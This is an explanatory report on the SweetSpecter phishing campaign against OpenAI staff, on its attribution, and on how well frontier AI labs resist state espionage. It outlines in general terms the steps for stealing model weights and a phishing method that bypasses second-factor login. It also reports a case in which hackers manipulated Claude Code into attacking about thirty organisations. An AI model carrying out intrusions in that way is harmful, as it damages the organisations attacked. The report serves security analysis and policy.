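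The evidence is firmer for two Central Asian targets. Talos reported that one of the 2023 samples went to users in Uzbekistan's foreign ministry, and STS caught the emails sent to the Kazakh agency.

These targets would interest spies more than criminals, who have little use for an Angolan ministry's letters. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the group tried to make money from its break-ins. Many of the scanned government papers it used as decoys did not seem to be available online, which suggests that the group had stolen some of them in earlier break-ins.

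It is harder to say which government would have wanted the information. Cisco Talos correctly noted that Chinese hackers had targeted Uzbekistan before and that the Uzbek foreign ministry fitted the scope of Chinese intelligence activity abroad. But several other governments would also like to read the mail of Central Asian, Indian and Latvian diplomats. The Korean decoys do not point clearly to any state.

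In CyberScoop's *Chinese-aligned hacking group targeted more than a dozen government agencies, researchers find*, Vitor Ventura, the lead security researcher at Talos, called the group "extremely aggressive" and noted that it had already developed a second trojan, SpiceRAT. But he said there was not yet enough evidence to tie the group to any government agency or known contractor. Proofpoint likewise could not link the attacks to a specific state objective with high confidence.

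The clearest statement about Chinese state interests concerns the group behind Operation Diplomatic Specter, not SweetSpecter. Unit 42 had high confidence that a single group ran that operation on behalf of "Chinese state-aligned interests". This wording does not name an agency, and the group could be a contractor.

State backing for the SugarGh0st group is therefore plausible but unproven. Given the targets, the hackers were more likely than not collecting information for some government, and the language traces make China the leading candidate.

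### How "suspected" became "state-sponsored"

Some accounts had overstated what was known about the attacker before OpenAI was involved. Talos had reported with low confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese, but in February 2024 STS wrote that Talos had concluded that a "government-backed group" from a third country had presumably created SugarGh0st.

In October 2024, OpenAI's case study called the group "suspected China-based", and the heading of its web version used "China-linked". Neither phrase means that the Chinese government was involved. Fiegerman similarly wrote of "apparent ties to China", but The Washington Times referred to "China-based cyberattackers" without qualification.

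Other coverage added government backing to OpenAI's description of the group. The headlines of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says China-Backed Phishing Attempt Targeted Employees* and Firstpost's *OpenAI claims to have foiled China-backed election interference, phishing attacks* (2024) both attribute "China-backed" to OpenAI, which had not used the term for this group. Sjouwerman (2024), in *Chinese Threat Actor Targets OpenAI With Spear-Phishing Attacks*, kept the word "suspected" but added state sponsorship, describing a "suspected Chinese state-sponsored threat actor".

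Some of the confusion probably came from the other cases in OpenAI's report. One involved CyberAv3ngers, which public reports had tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, so a government link was reasonable there. *Iran and China-linked actors used ChatGPT for preparing attacks* (Paganini, 2024) grouped the cases as the work of "Iranian and Chinese state-sponsored hackers". *ChatGPT is being used to disrupt elections around the world, OpenAI warns* (Cuthbertson, 2024) similarly referred in a subheading to groups "affiliated with regimes in China, Iran and Russia", though it called them suspects.

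Chinese officials do not appear to have responded specifically to the SweetSpecter case. Fiegerman reported only the government's general denials and its accusation that outsiders organise smear campaigns. The closest thing to a direct reply came after a later OpenAI report, in which four of the ten sample cases likely originated in China. Liu Pengyu, spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said that China develops AI "for good" and opposes theft, tampering and leaking, according to *OpenAI Says Significant Number of Recent ChatGPT Misuses Likely Came From China*, a news story reposted by Tiger Brokers.

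## What does the campaign show about state interest in frontier AI labs?

The campaign shows that one hacking group tried to get into a frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable AI models. It is weaker evidence of government interest, because nobody has established whom the group works for. The emails also failed, so nobody saw which files the hackers would have taken. Later cases give better evidence of Chinese interest in American AI, but most of them did not involve breaking into a lab.

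### What were the attackers after?

Proofpoint thought the attackers were likely seeking "non-public information about generative artificial intelligence" because the lure mentioned an AI tool and went to a very small number of AI experts. It also cited the sender's wish to reach "technical personnel" and interest in one particular piece of software.

The choice of targets is the strongest of these reasons. Attackers who write to fewer than ten people, all connected with one AI company, presumably want something that company has. The lure is weaker evidence, because a convincing story for OpenAI's staff would mention ChatGPT whatever the attackers wanted to steal. The targeting of engineers is also weaker evidence, because they run customer databases and internal networks as well as doing research, which makes them useful to almost any intruder. The malware doesn't indicate what the attackers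 wanted, because the group had used the same trojan against foreign ministries.

The attackers may instead have wanted customer data. By late 2023 more than 100 million people were using ChatGPT every week, and some were typing in business plans, draft documents and personal problems. SweetSpecter had mostly spied on governments, so it might have wanted to know what officials were asking. It had apparently also targeted an American telecommunications company, another business that holds a lot of data about its customers.

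The attackers might also have wanted a foothold for later attacks. They could have used an employee's real email account to write to OpenAI's partners and customers, and the emails would have passed checks for forged senders. Or they might have wanted to learn how OpenAI detects hackers among its users, since the group had ChatGPT accounts at some point.

Proofpoint's explanation is still the most likely, because OpenAI's research set it apart from the many other companies that hold customer data. But the published evidence doesn't rule out the alternatives, and one infected computer could have served several aims.

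### Did US restrictions prompt the attack?

Proofpoint also noted that the campaign coincided with a Reuters report of 8 May 2024 about US efforts to limit Chinese access to generative AI. It raised the possibility that China-aligned hackers would target people with access to the technology if the United States cut Chinese organisations off from it.

The Reuters report cannot have prompted the preparations. Proofpoint first saw the malicious files on the day the report came out, and according to Cisco Talos, the domain for the attackers' server dates from March, at least five weeks earlier. Even if the attackers read the report and sent their emails within hours, they would already have needed a list of targets and a decoy full of plausible error messages. The domain doesn't prove that they had OpenAI in mind in March, since the same server could have controlled malware on anyone's computer.

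The wider dispute over access is a more plausible motive, but it doesn't explain why the emails went out in May 2024. The United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so for a year and a half the Chinese government had already had a reason to look for other ways to catch up. China would probably have wanted a leading lab's research even without any restrictions.

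### What could one staff computer have given them?

A lab's most valuable knowledge includes algorithmic insights, the ideas and methods behind its models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by the American research organisation RAND, explains why these are hard to protect. They are spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, and some can be revealed in a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

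SugarGh0st was well suited to collecting this kind of information because it could copy files, take screenshots and log whatever the employee typed. A researcher's messages might show which experiments had worked and which had failed, and a rival could then avoid spending money on repeating the failures. An employee outside research might have had only release plans, contracts or contact lists, but the trojan would also have recorded any passwords that person typed.

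The New York Times reported in July 2024 that an intruder had stolen details of OpenAI's technology from an internal discussion forum in early 2023. According to the report, the intruder did not reach the systems where the company builds its models, and OpenAI's executives believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

Stealing a model itself is much harder. A trained model consists of numbers called model weights, and whoever copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Companies normally keep the weights of their large models on servers, so a trojan on a laptop would not have found them there. The attackers would have had to:

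- obtain the login of someone allowed to use those servers, which might have meant moving from the first victim's computer to a colleague's
- get past any further checks, such as a second login step or a colleague's approval
- find the weights and copy them in a usable form
- send a very large file out of the network without anyone stopping the transfer

Sending stolen model weights out of a lab is hard because the files are so large. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 175 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 350 gigabytes, which would take almost eight hours to send over a connection of 100 megabits per second. A security team that watches for unusual transfers has a fair chance of noticing that. A screenshot of a research plan takes up less than 0.001 per cent as much space as the weights.

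An infected laptop could still have been the start of such a theft. *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary of an earlier RAND study by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists 38 ways to attack model weights, grouped into nine categories. SugarGh0st would have helped with two of those categories, running unauthorised code and misusing existing credentials.

### Phishing in AI policy circles

The closest parallel came two years later, and Proofpoint again found it. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) describes how TA419, a group the company considers China-aligned, posed as well-known experts in July 2026 to steal login details. The campaign was about as small as SweetSpecter's. Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets at a handful of organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Chinese Hackers Impersonated Ex-US Official to Steal Emails From AI Experts* (2026), a reprinted Reuters story.

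Greig (2026) reported in *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments* that the emails began on 8 July. The hackers first posed as Lynne Parker, a former White House science official, and then as Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist and foreign policy expert. They invited people to join an "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or contribute to a Senate report on AI export controls, neither of which existed.

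TA419 was more patient than SweetSpecter, which attached its malware to the email. According to *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* (Otto, 2026), TA419's opening messages contained no password request or login link. The hackers sent a link only after someone replied, and it led through several websites to a fake login page for OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service.

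Part of the login ran through Microsoft's real systems. The victim could enter a password and complete the second login step as usual while the attackers captured the session information that keeps a browser logged in. Extra login steps therefore gave less protection than the victim might have expected. A filter for dangerous attachments would not have found any.

TA419 had also posed as a senior Anthropic employee that February to target an AI policy analyst at an American think tank. It asked the analyst for feedback on the US military's use of Claude, which was controversial at the time.

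The July targets worked at universities, think tanks and law firms. Greig's headline mentions AI firms, but the article does not list any among TA419's targets. *State-linked actor targets US AI policy experts in credential phishing campaigns* (Jones, 2026) described the aim as insight into US strategy and regulation. The case is therefore good evidence that someone wanted to know what the United States would do about AI, but little evidence of interest in how labs build their models.

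The link to the Chinese state is again less direct than some of the coverage suggests. Otto noted that Proofpoint had not directly tied the activity to the Chinese government, while Greig called the groups "government-backed", but qualified this with "allegedly". The targets do fit a government's interests. Since at least April 2025, TA419 had gone after think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan, and Otto mentions no attempt to make money. Proofpoint named no victims and did not say whether any attempts had succeeded.

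### Getting in through a job, or not needing to get in

A spy who gets a job at a lab doesn't have to trick anyone into opening a file. In a securities filing before its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Anthropic also warned in the filing that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on people after they join.

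The statement is first-hand evidence that such applications happen, but it does not identify the applicants. Some may not be spies. North Korea, for example, has placed remote workers at many American companies under false identities, often mainly to collect their salaries. Companies also have a legal incentive to tell investors about every risk they can think of, so the warning about pressure on staff doesn't mean Anthropic has found a case of it.

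Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. A company can collect these answers by sending the stronger model large numbers of questions, without access to the lab's offices or network. In September 2026 the NSA, FBI and CISA accused six China-based AI firms of doing this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The technique is common and often legitimate, for example when a company makes a smaller version of its own model.

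The agencies' accusation concerns companies that want better products, and it does not establish that the Chinese government ordered the distillation. It still matters for SweetSpecter's likely motive, because it shows that a rival can get part of what a lab has without hacking anyone. But distillation transfers only some of a model's abilities. A rival would still need a spy or a hacker to get the model's weights, the methods used to train it, or a model that the lab has not released.

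Some state hackers are interested in AI companies mainly for their products. Anthropic's *Disrupting AI espionage* describes a campaign that the company detected in September 2025, in which hackers manipulated its Claude Code tool into trying to break into about thirty other organisations around the world, including large technology companies and government agencies. They succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic had high confidence that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, a much firmer judgement than anyone has published about SweetSpecter.

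Propagandists have also taken an interest in the labs. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation of Chinese origin that targeted OpenAI and the construction of data centres in the United States. The operators did not need access to confidential information, because they wanted to turn the public against AI infrastructure. They tried to exploit existing concerns about energy prices and the effects on local communities, but OpenAI found no sign that the operation had reached many people.

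### How well could a lab resist a stronger attack?

By late 2026 the labs were openly preparing for state espionage. According to a Financial Times report from November 2026, summarised by Constantin, OpenAI had hired from the CIA, put turnstiles in its offices and closed off some areas with "tented spaces". Its head of corporate security had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic had recruited from the US intelligence community for jobs that involve watching for risks among its own staff. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents needed permission to enter the building where the company's most advanced AI team worked.

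Most of these measures are meant to stop spies who apply for a job, walk into a building or put pressure on an employee. They show little about how well the companies protect their computers. The usual measure of that is a scale of five security levels that RAND proposed in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). At each higher level, a lab should be able to stop a stronger kind of attack.

| Level | Attacks it should stop |
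|---|---|
| 1 | Attempts by amateurs |
| 2 | Opportunistic attempts by professional hackers |
| 3 | Attacks by cybercrime syndicates or by insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking organisations |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

The gap between the last two levels is large. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes level 5 attackers as having state-level infrastructure and expertise "years ahead of the public state of the art". A lab can't prepare for such attackers just by studying attacks that security companies have published.

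On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said on the record that neither was fully at level 3.

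Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair criticism, because outsiders can miss defences that a company keeps secret. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report. But Anthropic had already conceded the main point in a risk report that August, where it described sophisticated insiders and some state attacks as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. Those state attacks combine several zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Anthropic added that no frontier developer could stop such attackers.

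An earlier estimate was similar. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier labs were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, and that a few might have started on parts of level 4.

Reaching the higher levels would be expensive and inconvenient. Rosen said labs would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information, according to Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. These measures could slow research. A lab that adopts them alone may fall behind its competitors, which supports the view of Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, that labs should be "required to do a lot more".

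Attackers could also steal models from the leading data centres or disable the sites for months with fairly cheap sabotage, according to a 2025 study covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. Edouard Harris, who co-wrote the study, said that dozens of sites might be impossible to upgrade to the necessary level of security.

OpenAI's success in May 2024 is therefore weak evidence of how it would fare against a determined state. RAND's levels depend on how much skill and effort goes into an attack, and a government's hackers can launch one that takes little of either. SweetSpecter's tools were old and already documented, so a lab could have stopped them with security well below level 4. An attacker with more resources could have used an unknown flaw, bribed an employee or gone through a supplier, and an email filter would not have helped against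 any of these.

Even well-defended organisations struggle against stronger attacks. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) says US officials suspect that hackers tied to China broke into several government agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. The attacks involved Artex, an AI tool that can automate hacking.

Tools like this may also make RAND's scale too reassuring, because it assumes that only a few well-funded states have the most dangerous abilities. In its September 2026 report on attackers' use of Claude, Anthropic argued that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individual hackers. If so, a lab at level 3 has to worry about many more attackers than the few governments RAND had in mind for levels 4 and 5.
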